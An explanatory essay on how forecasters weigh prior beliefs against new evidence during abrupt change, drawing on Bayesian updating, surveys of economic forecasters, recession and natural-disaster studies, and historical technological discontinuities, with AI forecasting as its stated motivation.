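# Do forecasters fall back on priors during technological discontinuities, and what does this mean for AI?

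## How a forecaster combines a prior with new evidence

Almost any forecast, whether of next year's inflation or next year's best AI score on a test, combines a prior with a signal. The prior is what the forecaster believed before the latest evidence, including any long-run average or model she relies on. The signal is a new, usually noisy, piece of evidence about the same quantity. Economists and psychologists have studied for decades how people combine the two, mostly with surveys of economic forecasters and simple laboratory games. Their work matters for AI because governments and companies look to experts for warning of large changes, and experts' earlier beliefs are least reliable when such changes happen.

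Suppose a technology suddenly improves and a panel of experts barely changes its forecasts. The experts may have rightly discounted the jump as a fluke, or they may have put so much weight on their old beliefs that no single piece of evidence could have changed their forecasts much. In the second case, their steady forecasts and their agreement with one another reflect what they thought a year earlier, and an outsider learns little about the technology from either. To tell these cases apart, we need some idea of how much a sensible forecaster should change their forecast.

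### The updating rule

The usual benchmark is Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It takes a simple form when the prior and the error in the signal both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The revised forecast is then a weighted average, as Baley and Veldkamp (2022), in *Bayesian learning*, set out:

forecast = w × prior + (1 − w) × signal

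w = precision of the prior ÷ (precision of the prior + precision of the signal)

Here w is the weight on the prior, a number between 0 and 1. Precision is one divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation), so a confident belief or an accurate measurement has high precision.

Suppose a forecaster expects a technology to improve by 10 points this year, with a standard deviation of 2. A new measurement puts the improvement at 30, with a standard deviation of 4. The precisions are 1/4 and 1/16, so w, the weight on her prior, is 0.25 ÷ 0.3125, or 0.8. Her new forecast is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14. If the measurement had been as precise as her prior, w would have been 0.5 and the forecast 20.

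The forecaster was right to raise the forecast by only 4 points, even though the evidence came in at three times the expected figure, because a noisy signal calls for a high weight on the prior. Falling back on priors is a mistake only when that weight, w, is higher than the two precisions justify. This is called under-reaction, and setting w too low is called overreaction. Conrad and Lahiri (2024), in *Heterogeneous Expectations among Professional Forecasters*, make the same point about economists, whose priors make their forecasts sticky even when they update rationally. In one of their examples, a survey of German financial institutions about eurozone inflation, the consensus forecast (the panel's average) three years ahead was close to the European Central Bank's target of just under 2%, regardless of the year being forecast. The averages for different years diverged only as those years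 approached and informative data arrived.

Repeated signals reduce the weight of the prior. *Conjugate priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2022) gives a formula for several measurements, in which the precision of the evidence grows in proportion to their number. If the forecaster in the example sees one reading after another averaging 30, her forecast rises to 14, then 16.7, then 18.6, then 20. An onlooker might mistake this gradual change for stubbornness, but each step is optimal if the errors in the readings are independent. Four readings from the same flawed test share its errors, so together they are worth little more than one.

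The rule also assumes that the quantity is fixed, so each new reading gets less weight than the one before. The first has a weight of 0.2 and the sixteenth only 0.05. A forecaster who thinks the quantity drifts from year to year should give new readings more weight, because her old evidence goes out of date. Baley and Veldkamp use the Kalman filter for this case, a version of the same rule for changing quantities, in which the weight on news settles at a level above zero. With a measurement error of 4, that level is about 0.22 if the yearly drift has a standard deviation of 1, and about 0.62 if the standard deviation is 4. Two people who have the same data and make no mistakes in arithmetic can therefore react very differently to the same news, because they disagree about how much the quantity drifts.

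Orloff and Bloom show that under the simple rule, the revised belief is always narrower than the prior, whatever the signal. This odd feature matters a good deal when change is abrupt. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 2 to about 1.8, even though the reading of 30 was some four and a half standard deviations from what the forecaster expected. Most people would start to doubt their model after such a shock, but the rule doesn't allow for that doubt because it treats the bell curve and both precisions as known.

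A small change to the prior allows a much larger revision. Suppose the forecaster gives a 99% chance to the old pace of 10 points and a 1% chance to a new pace of 30, each with a standard deviation of 2. Before the news, her average forecast is 10.2, almost indistinguishable from the first forecaster's. After the same reading of 30, the odds favour the new pace by more than 200 to 1, and her forecast rises to 29.9. A prior with two peaks can also break the rule that noisier signals lead to smaller revisions. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* extends that rule well beyond the bell curve, but only for priors that are log-concave, which roughly means they have a single peak and tails that thin out quickly. Without that condition, extra noise can make the revised forecast more extreme.

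### Outliers, jumps and changes of pace

That leap to 29.9 assumes that the reading had only ordinary measurement error. But a surprising reading may be an outlier, a single observation after which the old pattern resumes. It may reflect a lasting jump in level, after which the technology improves at its old pace from a higher base. Or the growth rate may have changed. The last two are regime shifts, meaning lasting changes in the process that generates the data.

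Imagine an index of performance that has risen by 10 points a year and stands at 120. The next reading is 150, where the trend implied 130. With measurement noise left out, the possible futures are these:

| What happened | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 150 | 140 | 150 | 220 |
| Jump in level | 150 | 160 | 170 | 240 |
| Growth rises to 30 a year | 150 | 180 | 210 | 420 |

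The rows are identical in year 1, so even a skilled forecaster cannot tell them apart from the reading alone. Statistical procedures for classifying odd observations have the same limit when the observation is the latest in the series. By year 10 the cases are far apart, but a warning then is of little use. Until more data arrive, the forecaster has to fall back on her sense of how common each kind of event is. If she thinks, after seeing the number, that a freak reading and a lasting change of pace are equally likely, her average forecast for underlying growth is 20, even though she does not expect to see that figure.

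The same surprise can call for more learning in one setting and less in another. In the experiment behind *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, people moved a shield to block the next shot from a cannon. In one condition, extreme shots were oddballs, unrelated to where later shots would land. In the other, they marked changepoints, or lasting changes in the cannon's aim. An ideal learner should learn less from an extreme shot in the oddball condition and more in the changepoint condition. Participants did much the same, leaving the shield alone after oddballs and moving it a long way after changepoints. *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* reports a similar split. After moderate errors, people updated roughly in proportion to the error in both settings, but after extreme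 errors they updated more in the changepoint setting. This difference was largest among the people who predicted most accurately. So people can tell oddballs from changepoints when a game contains only one kind of surprise, but someone forecasting a technology can't count on facing only one kind.

A technological discontinuity is a jump in a technology's performance, or a lasting change in its rate of progress, that the earlier trend did not imply. AI Impacts, a research group that has collected historical cases, uses a narrower definition. In its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure substantially above an extrapolation of past progress, and its size is measured in years of progress at the past rate. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), also by AI Impacts, gives the example of a measure that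 had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now at 800. It has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a 95-year discontinuity.

Jumps in progress and changes in its pace sometimes happen together. When the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft broke the airspeed record in 1956, the gain equaled 19 years of earlier progress, and the record's average growth rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. In 1987 a new compound raised the maximum temperature at which any material superconducts by the equivalent of 140 years of earlier progress, and the pace rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. But the land speed record changed pace without a large jump, so a forecaster watching only for jumps would have missed the change. The record never ran more than ten years ahead of its linear trend, yet its growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the time jet-propelled cars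 arrived.

Whether a change counts as a discontinuity also depends on the curve the forecaster expected. AI Impacts looked at the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. Assuming that past progress was linear or exponential, it found eleven discontinuities, each equal to between ten and a hundred years of progress at past rates. It found none when it assumed hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. The same ships would have surprised a forecaster who expected linear or exponential growth but not one who expected hyperbolic growth, only because their priors differed.

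### Testing whether a panel absorbs news late

Economists can't directly observe how much weight a forecaster puts on her prior, so they infer it from surveys. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) describes the best-known one, the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968 and now questions around 40 forecasters each quarter. Respondents give single-number forecasts and also assign probabilities to ranges of outcomes.

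Disagreement is the spread of forecasts across people at one moment, whereas uncertainty is the width of one person's probability distribution. Everyone on a panel can give the same figure while each is very unsure of it. Conrad and Lahiri note that forecasters can also give very different figures while each is confident in their own.

The standard test of how quickly a panel takes in news comes from Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*. Information rigidity is the degree to which consensus forecasts absorb news late, so that revisions predict later errors. The test is a regression across many survey rounds:

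outcome − consensus forecast = α + β × (latest consensus forecast − previous consensus forecast for the same outcome)

If forecasters had all the available information and used it properly, β would be zero, because nothing known at the time of the forecast could predict its error. A β above zero means that when the consensus moves up, it usually has further to rise.

The earlier example shows how such a slope arises. Suppose a hundred forecasters share a prior of 10 and the truth is 30. Each gets her own noisy reading of the truth and gives it a weight of 0.2. The errors in the readings cancel on average, so the consensus moves from 10 to 14. The revision is 4 and the remaining error is 16, so the slope β is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. In this noisy-information model, everyone updates constantly from imperfect evidence, and the weight on news is 1/(1 + β), here 1/5. A β of 1 would mean a weight of one half.

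Each forecaster in this example updated correctly, yet the consensus is predictably too low because the panel as a whole had more information than any one member. A single forecaster's revision reflects the noise in her own reading (a reading of 38 moves her by 5.6 points and one of 22 by 2.4), and over many episodes it would not predict her own error. Testing whether individuals under-react therefore requires running the regression on individual forecasts. Conrad and Lahiri describe models in which individuals overreact to news while the consensus still under-reacts.

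A positive β could also come from sticky information, where people look at the news only now and then but take in all of it when they do. If a fifth of the panel updates fully and the rest keep their old figure, the consensus again moves a fifth of the way. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, compared this model with the noisy-information model using surveys of consumers and professionals after shocks to monetary policy, technology and oil prices. Errors in inflation forecasts took between six months and a year to halve, which is slow enough to matter for the economy, and the professionals were no quicker than the consumers. Some of the patterns fitted sticky information and others fitted noisy information, so the evidence did not settle which model was right.

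The test has limits when change is abrupt. It summarises many periods, most of them ordinary, in a single slope. *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes* (2022), which examines forecasts of firms' sales, found that errors rise with revisions when the revisions are small or moderate, but that forecasters seem to treat large changes differently. A slope estimated mostly from ordinary periods may therefore be a poor guide to a discontinuity. The usual tests of rationality also assume a process with a constant average and variance, and a regime shift violates that assumption. Forecasters who had sensibly given the shift a 1% chance may still make a run of errors in one direction while they work out what has happened, and a regression over those months can show a positive β. The test also needs outcomes, so nobody can yet run it on forecasts of what AI will do in 2040.

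Researchers have given three answers to what happens to w when the world changes abruptly. One is that priors gain weight, because new data are harder to interpret in turbulent times and forecasters fall back on their long-run beliefs; Conrad and Lahiri cite evidence of this from past crises. Another is that priors lose weight, because a big enough shock reduces confidence in the old model and people then take in news faster than usual. The third, largely from psychology, is that people under-react where change is more common than they think and overreact where it is rarer.

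## The view that forecasters lean on priors in bad times

The best support for the idea that forecasters rely more on priors in bad times comes from a study of economists, Patton and Timmermann's *Why do forecasters disagree?* (2010). They asked why professional forecasters give different figures when they can all see the same official statistics, and concluded that forecasters start from different priors or use different models. They also reported that disagreement is widest in recessions, when forecasters seem to put more weight on their priors. They made a strong case that priors differ, but their evidence that the weight on priors rises in recessions is weaker and depends on how they built their model.

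### Disagreement at long and short range

Patton and Timmermann used a monthly survey by Consensus Economics, a London firm that polls banks, companies and research institutes. Respondents forecast US GDP growth and consumer price inflation for the current calendar year and the next, so the figures for each year from 1991 to 2008 were forecast in 24 monthly rounds, from 24 months before the end of the year to one month before. Each round had between 15 and 33 forecasters, with an average of 26.

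Patton and Timmermann fixed the year being forecast and tracked how disagreement among forecasters changed as that year approached. Economists more often fix the forecast horizon, say at one year ahead, and track disagreement over time. Disagreement may then fall just because the economy has become calmer, as the US economy did after the mid-1980s.

If forecasters used the same model and disagreed only because they had picked up slightly different news about the current economy, their disagreement would shrink towards zero at long range, because they would all predict the same long-run average. Growth and inflation tend to return to normal levels, so this month's news has little bearing on a forecast for two years ahead. Using values close to their estimates, Patton and Timmermann calculated that less than a third of a current signal remains after 24 months.

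Now suppose that forecasters disagree about the long-run average itself. This affects their forecasts most at long range, when they have little else to go on, and hardly at all once most of the year's data are in. Their forecasts should then differ most at long range, as they did in the survey. The table gives the average standard deviation across forecasters, in percentage points.

| Months ahead | GDP growth | Inflation |
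|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Patton and Timmermann cite a finding by the economists Lahiri and Sheng that survey forecasts of growth and inflation 24 months ahead are very similar to forecasts ten years ahead. So even two years ahead, most forecasters give something close to their long-run view. Lahiri and Sheng attribute this anchoring to Bayesian updating.

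The same forecasters also tended to stay more optimistic or more pessimistic than the rest of the panel. Patton and Timmermann sorted them into thirds each year by their forecasts and counted how many were in the same third the next year. By chance, 33% would be. For growth forecasts made more than a year ahead, 66% of the most optimistic third and 58% of the most pessimistic third stayed where they were, and only 8.5% of the pessimists became optimists. Persistence was weaker at horizons of a year or less, at 63% for the optimists and 45% for the pessimists. Inflation forecasts followed a similar pattern. Differences in news should be temporary, so priors are a more natural explanation for these lasting differences in outlook.

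### The weight on the prior

To measure the two sources of disagreement, Patton and Timmermann built a model in which each forecaster has a fixed belief about the long-run average and also makes the best forecast she can from the data. Her published forecast is a weighted average of the two:

forecast = w × long-run belief + (1 − w) × data-based forecast

w = E[e²] ÷ (κ² + E[e²])

E[e²] is the average squared error of the data-based forecast at that horizon. It is large two years ahead and small one month ahead, so w falls as the year approaches. κ (kappa) sets how willing forecasters are to let the data override their long-run beliefs. They ignore the data if κ is zero and ignore their priors if it is very large. The formula is the Bayesian updating rule with κ² in place of the prior's variance, so a low κ is equivalent to a confident prior. Patton and Timmermann assumed that all forecasters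 have the same κ.

For growth, they estimated κ at 0.55. If the data-based forecast is typically wrong by 0.3 percentage points, the weight on the prior, w, is 0.09 ÷ (0.30 + 0.09), or about 0.23. If it is typically wrong by a full point, w is about 0.77. When forecasters read the data identically, their disagreement is w times the spread of their priors, so two forecasters whose beliefs about long-run growth are a point apart would publish forecasts 0.23 points apart in the first case and 0.77 in the second.

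Patton and Timmermann then tested whether everyone in the panel had the same priors. They rejected this clearly for growth (a test statistic of 12.98, against a 5% critical value of 2.71) and narrowly for inflation (2.97). They could not reject the hypothesis that everyone had the same signals. The growth model fitted the survey almost as well when they removed differences in signals, but when they removed differences in priors it fitted badly except at the shortest horizons.

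The result on signals is less decisive than it looks. In the model, forecasters see one another's past forecasts, and any private knowledge about a month's data becomes common knowledge a month later. Such private signals could never explain much disagreement about the distant future. The survey-based estimate of how much these signals vary is also very imprecise. For growth, the estimated standard deviation of private noise is zero, with a standard error of 2.3. The argument that signals fade is weaker for inflation, because its persistence in the main model is 0.981 a month, so about 63% of a signal would remain after two years.

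The economist Robin Hanson objected to how Patton and Timmermann worded their finding. In *Disagreement Is Far*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that they "speak sloppily" when they say that differences in information cannot explain the disagreement. In his view, they had ruled out only differences in late-breaking news about the economy. Forecasters might still have different background information that leads them to prefer different models. One economist may have studied many countries' recoveries from banking crises, while another has studied the history of productivity. Their long-run forecasts would differ because they know different things, but the whole difference would count as a difference in priors in Patton and Timmermann's model.

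Hanson's objection is a good one, and it affects what an outsider should do about the disagreement. Having forecasters compare their evidence would help if they know different things, but they have little to teach one another if they simply start from different hunches. Patton and Timmermann acknowledge a related limit, which is that the long-run beliefs in their analysis could stand for different statistical models, or for models estimated on different stretches of history because forecasters disagree about when the economy last changed. Their eighteen years of data were too few to tell these explanations apart. For example, a forecaster who dates a change in trend to 1995 and one who sees no change at all can use the same method on the same series and still expect different growth.

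The panel did not converge as data accumulated over the 18 years. Forecasters who had filed more reports disagreed with one another about as much as those who had filed fewer. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2008) offer a reason in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*. The standard result is that people who see the same endless stream of signals will end up agreeing if they know how the signals relate to the truth. They proved that even very slight uncertainty about that relationship can leave people in substantial disagreement permanently.

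### What changes in a recession

So far the weight on the prior depends only on the horizon. Patton and Timmermann began with simple correlations to see whether it also depends on the state of the economy. Forecasters disagreed more about growth in years when they expected less of it. The correlation between the consensus growth forecast and disagreement was negative at 23 of the 24 horizons and statistically significant at 14, none longer than 15 months. Disagreement about inflation tended to rise with the expected rate, though only six of the 24 correlations were significant.

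Patton and Timmermann then used the corporate default spread to gauge bad times. This is the extra yield on medium-grade (BAA) corporate bonds over the safest (AAA) ones, and it widens in downturns, when investors worry about companies failing. During the sample it ranged from 0.55 percentage points in calm years to 3.38 in December 2008. They measured disagreement here by the variance across forecasters and regressed its logarithm on the logarithm of the spread, allowing for the normal level of disagreement at each horizon. The coefficient was 0.43 for growth and 0.78 for inflation, and both were highly significant. When the spread doubles, the variance tends to be about 35% higher for growth forecasts and 72% higher for inflation forecasts, which means standard deviations about 16% and 31% higher.

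These regressions show that disagreement rises in bad times, but not why. For that, Patton and Timmermann went back to their model and let κ vary with the spread:

log κ² = a + b × log(default spread)

A negative b means that forecasters put more weight on their priors when the spread is wide. For growth, b was −4.45 with a standard error of 2.28, which is significant at the 10% level but not quite at the usual 5%. For inflation, b was +1.19 with a standard error of 4.56, which is the opposite sign from what the theory predicts and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The inflation model as a whole also failed its test of fit.

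The evidence for a shift towards priors therefore comes from growth forecasts alone, even though disagreement about inflation followed the spread more closely. Something other than the weight on priors must have made the inflation forecasts diverge, and it could have affected the growth forecasts as well. Even before the spread was added, the inflation model underpredicted disagreement at horizons of three months or less, where it gave forecasters' priors a weight of 5% or less. Patton and Timmermann called this a puzzle.

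The estimate for growth is also very large. Taken literally, it means that doubling the default spread divides κ² by about 22. A forecaster who previously gave equal weight to her prior and the data would then give her prior 96%. Few people would expect so large a shift, and the standard error is wide enough to allow anything from almost no shift to an even larger one. The survey is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

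### Why noisier data would justify it

Forecasters have good reason to lean on their priors in a recession if economic signals get noisier when business is slow. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2004) built a theory on this idea in *Learning Asymmetries in Real Business Cycles* to explain why booms usually end abruptly while recoveries are gradual.

In their model, output equals the level of technology multiplied by the labour and capital in use, plus random noise. "Technology" here means the productivity of the whole economy, which people can't observe directly and have to infer from output. When firms employ many workers and machines, a change in technology has a large effect on output, while the noise stays the same size, so the change is easy to see. When firms cut back, the same change has a smaller effect and is harder to tell from noise.

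Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp justify the assumption about noise by imagining an economy of many businesses that share the same technology but have their own accidents, such as strikes and broken machines. In total output, the accidents partly cancel out but the effects of technology do not. If the accidents are independent, the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to the number of businesses operating, so with a fifth fewer businesses the ratio is a fifth lower.

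They checked the premise against the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The median forecast of GDP had larger errors when output was below its trend, at every horizon from one to four quarters, and the relationship was stronger at longer horizons. Disagreement also rose sharply near the bottom of recessions. This fits the theory but does not independently test the full model, because they chose the amount of noise to match the link between errors and output. The model also contains no disagreement, because everyone in it has the same beliefs. Noisy data lead to disagreement only if people also have different priors, as in Patton and Timmermann's account.

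The theory predicts that forecasters lean on their priors most at the bottom of a slump, and much less when conditions first worsen. At the end of a boom, output is still high and the data are still informative, so people quickly see the downturn and react sharply. In the US recession of 1990–91, for example, investment fell by 7% in three quarters. At the bottom of a slump, people learn more slowly because output is low and the first signs of recovery are hard to read.

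In this theory, priors gain weight when good data are scarce, so a technological discontinuity would make forecasters rely on them more only if good data about it are scarce. A jump in a technology that millions of people use and many researchers measure would produce plenty of data, giving forecasters less reason to fall back on their earlier views. They would have more reason to do so if the jump took place in a field that few people measure, or if the existing measures stopped working.

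### Recessions in other countries

Patton and Timmermann studied one country, while *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries* (Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek, 2009) covers all seven of the large, rich economies in the G7, using monthly surveys from October 1989 to October 2006. It measures disagreement by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the forecasts, so that a few extreme forecasts don't distort the result. To identify bad times, it uses dated recessions instead of a bond spread.

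Disagreement about real variables (GDP, consumption, investment and unemployment) was about 40% greater in recessions. The increase was 44% for GDP growth and only about 20% for inflation. France had no such rise in disagreement about GDP. In a later version of the paper, Dovern and colleagues reported that disagreement about real variables also rose in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. So the link between recessions and disagreement does not depend on the United States or on the default spread. But the two studies overlap, because both used Consensus Economics surveys from largely the same years.

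Dovern and colleagues did not estimate how much weight forecasters put on priors, and another of their findings complicates that explanation. They estimated how much of each variable's movement came from shocks with lasting effects. These shocks were larger in recessions, and forecasters disagreed more about GDP when the shocks were larger. When lasting shocks are larger, forecasters should put more weight on new data. But if recessions also make the data noisier, that is a reason to put more weight on priors, and theory alone does not show which effect is larger.

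German reunification in October 1990 was a lasting change in the structure of an economy, so it is closer to a discontinuity than an ordinary recession is. Forecasters' disagreement about Germany's real variables rose temporarily, but their disagreement about inflation and interest rates did not. This is one episode, at the very start of the survey, but it suggests that even a large structural change can increase disagreement on some questions without increasing it on others.

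Dovern and colleagues found that forecasters disagreed about 35% less on inflation, and 41% less on interest rates, where the central bank was independent of the government. Independence had little effect on disagreement about most real variables. A credible central bank gives forecasters a common belief about where inflation will settle. If they lean harder on that belief in a crisis, their forecasts will move closer together. Rising disagreement can therefore be a sign of leaning on priors only where the priors differ. Forecasters who share a prior could rely on it heavily and still agree closely with one another.

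### Does the weight on priors really rise?

Patton and Timmermann's forecasts run from 1990 to the end of 2008, a period with only three US recessions, the last of which was still under way when the data ended. The sample has 432 monthly rounds, but forecasts made in neighbouring months share most of their information, and the finding about disagreement in bad times depends on a handful of episodes. The default spread reached its highest value in the final month, so the financial crisis may account for much of the result.

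The spread is also an imperfect measure of the state of the economy because it reflects investors' fear of default, which can rise in a financial scare without a recession. Investors and forecasters may also become uncertain at the same time, in which case the spread and the disagreement would rise together even if the weight on priors stayed the same. The G7 study largely resolves this problem for disagreement because it used dated recessions, but it doesn't confirm the shift in κ.

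A more serious problem is that Patton and Timmermann assumed the effect would run through κ. They considered letting the default spread change the variety of private signals instead, but decided against it because those signals had explained so little in their main model. They also held each forecaster's long-run belief fixed. But a recession could easily drive those beliefs apart, if some forecasters decide that the economy has suffered permanent damage and others expect a full recovery. In the model, the wider disagreement would then look like forecasters putting more weight on their priors, when they had actually changed them.

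Because of the same assumption, Patton and Timmermann's estimate cannot separate sensible caution about poor data from stubbornness. In the theory of noisy data, a recession increases E[e²], the expected squared error of the data-based forecast, and w rises, as it should. Patton and Timmermann kept the size of shocks and the noise in the data constant over the business cycle, so any such effect had to show up as a lower κ.

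Patton and Timmermann did not measure how much weight each forecaster gave her prior. Forecasters joined and left the panel too often, so they inferred a common weight from the spread of the whole group's forecasts. Other models can produce some of the same patterns. Dovern (2015), in *A multivariate analysis of forecast disagreement*, found that forecasters who are far from the average tend to stay far from it, and that a model can reproduce this if some forecasters receive noisier signals than others. Noisier signals explain a lasting distance from the average better than they explain lasting optimism, though a forecaster who is slow to take in news would look like a persistent optimist while the economy was getting worse.

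A better test would follow the same forecasters through a crisis and compare each one's revisions with the news as it arrived. *Heterogeneity, Inattention, and Bayesian Updates* (Giacomini, Skreta and Turén, 2020) comes closer to this, using Bloomberg's survey of forecasters during the 2008–09 crisis.

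## The view that large shocks loosen priors

In *Models, Inattention and Bayesian Updates*, the working paper behind that study, Giacomini, Skreta and Turén (2018) concluded that forecasters trust their models in normal years but lose faith in them during a crisis. If so, priors lose weight during a crisis, when Patton and Timmermann would expect them to gain it.

A large shock could loosen priors in two ways. People who had been ignoring the news might start to read it, which would update their outdated forecasts without changing their models of the world. Or people might abandon those models. Economists have better evidence for the first, but most of it comes from natural disasters, which give forecasters little reason to doubt their models.

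### Paying attention to the news

In an average month, only 40% to 50% of the Bloomberg panel updated their forecasts. Giacomini and colleagues found that those who did were more accurate at every horizon. The updaters' average forecast also passed the standard tests of rationality at most horizons, while the average forecast of those who didn't update failed at most of them. Eight years of data give each test only eight observations, but the pattern suggests that some forecasters who seem attached to old beliefs have just neglected to update their forecasts.

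A shock that dominates the headlines should reduce the neglect. Baker, McElroy and Sheng (2020) tested this in *Expectation Formation Following Large, Unexpected Shocks*, matching forecasts for 54 countries between 1989 and 2014 to more than 1,000 natural disasters. Disasters suit this test because economic conditions don't cause them, whereas a recession is partly a product of the forces forecasters are trying to predict.

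They used the information-rigidity test. For GDP, the slope β was normally 0.555. After a disaster it fell by 0.286, to 0.269, so the weight on news, 1/(1 + β), rose from about 0.64 to about 0.79. Suppose news implies that growth will be 2 points lower than the panel had thought. In normal times, the consensus would fall by about 1.3 points in the first round, leaving 0.7 to go. After a disaster it would fall by about 1.6 points, leaving 0.4, so the panel would still under-react, but by much less.

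The slope alone cannot show whether each forecaster gave the news more weight or more forecasters looked at it. Baker and colleagues favour the second explanation. In their account, a highly visible disaster makes inattentive forecasters all update immediately, though each may trust her model as much as before.

This account also explains why disagreement falls among inattentive forecasters. Suppose ten people seldom check the data. Five still expect growth of 3%, while the other five have seen a weak report and expect 2%, so the standard deviation of their forecasts is half a point. A major earthquake then makes all ten look at the latest figures and revise their forecasts to about 1.5%. Their disagreement almost disappears because most of it came from some forecasts being based on older data than others.

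Attentive forecasters keep their figures up to date. Before the earthquake, ten of them might all expect growth of about 2%. Afterwards they have to judge how much damage it did and how quickly the country will rebuild. Some may expect reconstruction to make up the lost output within months, while others expect long disruption, so their forecasts can move apart. Baker and colleagues call this the uncertainty effect, to distinguish it from the attention effect. Disagreement in the whole panel can rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger and how many members belong to each group.

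Baker and colleagues point out that these disasters barely change the underlying economy, and that uncertainty may dominate in larger shocks. This limits what their result can show about discontinuities. A flood is closer to an outlier than to a regime shift. Forecasters have seen many floods and can take in the news quickly without revising their view of how an economy grows. Specialists who follow a technology every week also have few stale forecasts to update, so among them we should expect the uncertainty effect rather than the attention effect.

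### Slow revisions after a hurricane

Forecasters who pay more attention after a shock may still revise too little. Martinez (2025), in *How do Macroeconomic Expectations React to Extreme Weather Shocks?*, used two decades of forecasts by US business economists to estimate how they respond to a storm the size of Hurricane Katrina. The economists cut their growth forecasts immediately, but the total cut was more than double the immediate one. They also raised their inflation forecasts and lowered their interest rate forecasts.

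*The Expected Dynamic Macroeconomic Impacts of Tropical Cyclone Shocks* (Martinez, 2022), an earlier version of the work, shows where the difference comes from. It links two monthly Blue Chip surveys of business forecasters to get forecasts from 54 firms about every two weeks between 2001 and 2020. Martinez measured each storm by the damage estimates the press published within a week of landfall, as a share of GDP. Katrina's estimated damage was almost 1%.

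In ordinary times, these firms tended to revise too far. If a firm cut its forecast of the current quarter's growth by 1 point, it typically restored 0.28 points two weeks later. A storm changed this pattern. After one costing 1% of GDP, a cut of 1 point typically led to a further cut of 0.21. Adding up the chain of revisions gives the total:

total revision = (immediate effect + effect two weeks later) ÷ (1 − carry-over from one revision to the next)

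The immediate effect was −0.51 points and the later one −0.40, so the total is −0.91 ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about −1.15. Martinez gets −1.16 using unrounded numbers.

These estimates are uncertain. The total has a standard error of 0.39, so it could easily be half as large. It shrank to −0.67 when Martinez assumed that storms leave the carry-over unchanged. The larger figure therefore depends on how firms behaved after the biggest storms, and two of these, Katrina in 2005 and Harvey in 2017, account for most of the movement in growth forecasts.

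Martinez suggests that firms revise slowly after a large storm because they are waiting for better estimates of the damage. They had reason to wait, since early estimates typically understated the damage from the largest storms. Lack of staff is a less likely explanation, because large or publicly traded firms took in new information more slowly than small ones, and their total revisions ended up more than twice as large. Firms that revised often also did not respond significantly differently from those that seldom revised.

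Forecasters also disagreed about the storms in the way that Baker and colleagues would expect of attentive people. Private forecasters and the staff of the US Federal Reserve Board made similar estimates of the immediate effect, but the staff expected a full recovery within two quarters, while private forecasters expected only a partial one after three.

Martinez found slower revisions after a shock and Baker's team found faster ones, but both can be right because Martinez studied individual firms and Baker's team studied the consensus. Suppose that in a normal month half of a panel revises, and those who do go 20% too far. The consensus then moves 60% of the way to the correct value. After a disaster everyone revises, but each goes only 75% of the way, so the consensus also moves 75% and responds faster than before, even though those who revise are more cautious. The short gap between Martinez's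 surveys also matters, because a response that takes a month looks slow when the surveys are two weeks apart.

Martinez sees the drawn-out response as support for theories of delayed overshooting. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, found this pattern after shocks to the whole economy, when expectations moved too little at first and too far later on. They attribute the slow start to information being scattered among many people, which delays the average response, and the overshoot to people projecting recent changes too far into the future. The hurricane evidence fits the slow start better than the overshoot. The earlier version did not compare the revised forecasts with actual growth, so it cannot show that they ended up too low.

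### Losing faith in the model

The share of forecasters in the Bloomberg survey who changed their figures in a given month was about the same in 2008 and 2009 as in other years. So if priors loosened during the financial crisis, a change in attention was not the reason.

About 75 forecasters from banks, consulting firms, universities and government agencies took part in the survey. They predicted US consumer price inflation for each calendar year from 2007 to 2014, usually starting 18 months before the year ended, and could revise their forecasts at any time. They could see one another's latest forecasts on the screen, but this did not seem to make them copy each other. Giacomini and colleagues found that a model in which forecasters moved towards the consensus each month matched the survey much worse than one in which they responded to the monthly price data.

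In their preferred model, each forecaster starts from her own view of long-run inflation. Every month some of the panel update by Bayes' rule, and each of them gives the news this weight:

weight on news = precision of the latest news ÷ (faith + precision of all the news so far, including the latest)

Faith is the precision of the forecaster's prior. Giacomini and colleagues chose values for faith and the other unknowns to match the disagreement among forecasters in the survey and the error of their average forecast.

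The model matched the six normal years closely. For those years, estimated faith was about 322, equivalent to a standard deviation of only 0.06 percentage points, while the forecasters' starting views had a standard deviation of 0.67 points across the panel. Each forecaster behaved as if she knew inflation a year and a half ahead almost exactly, but their starting views differed so much that most had to be wrong. The forecasters were therefore strongly attached to their priors in normal years.

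The model failed in 2008–09. Disagreement rose until about 11 months before the end of the year being forecast and then fell, whereas the model predicted a steady decline like that of normal years. The error of the average forecast also dropped sharply at around that stage, by more than the model could explain. Estimated faith fell to about 8.5 for the two years together, and to 0.0001 for 2008 alone. Giacomini and colleagues concluded that forecasters had replaced their old models and become more accurate as a result.

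The fall in faith is weaker evidence than it seems, because the weight forecasters put on news depends on their faith relative to the precision of the news, and both fell. Between normal years and the crisis, estimated faith fell by a factor of about 38, and the precision of the monthly data fell by a factor of about 44. The formula then gives the first month's news a weight of about 0.15 in normal years and 0.13 in the crisis. By these estimates, forecasters were less sure of their models in 2008–09 but relied on them about as much as before.

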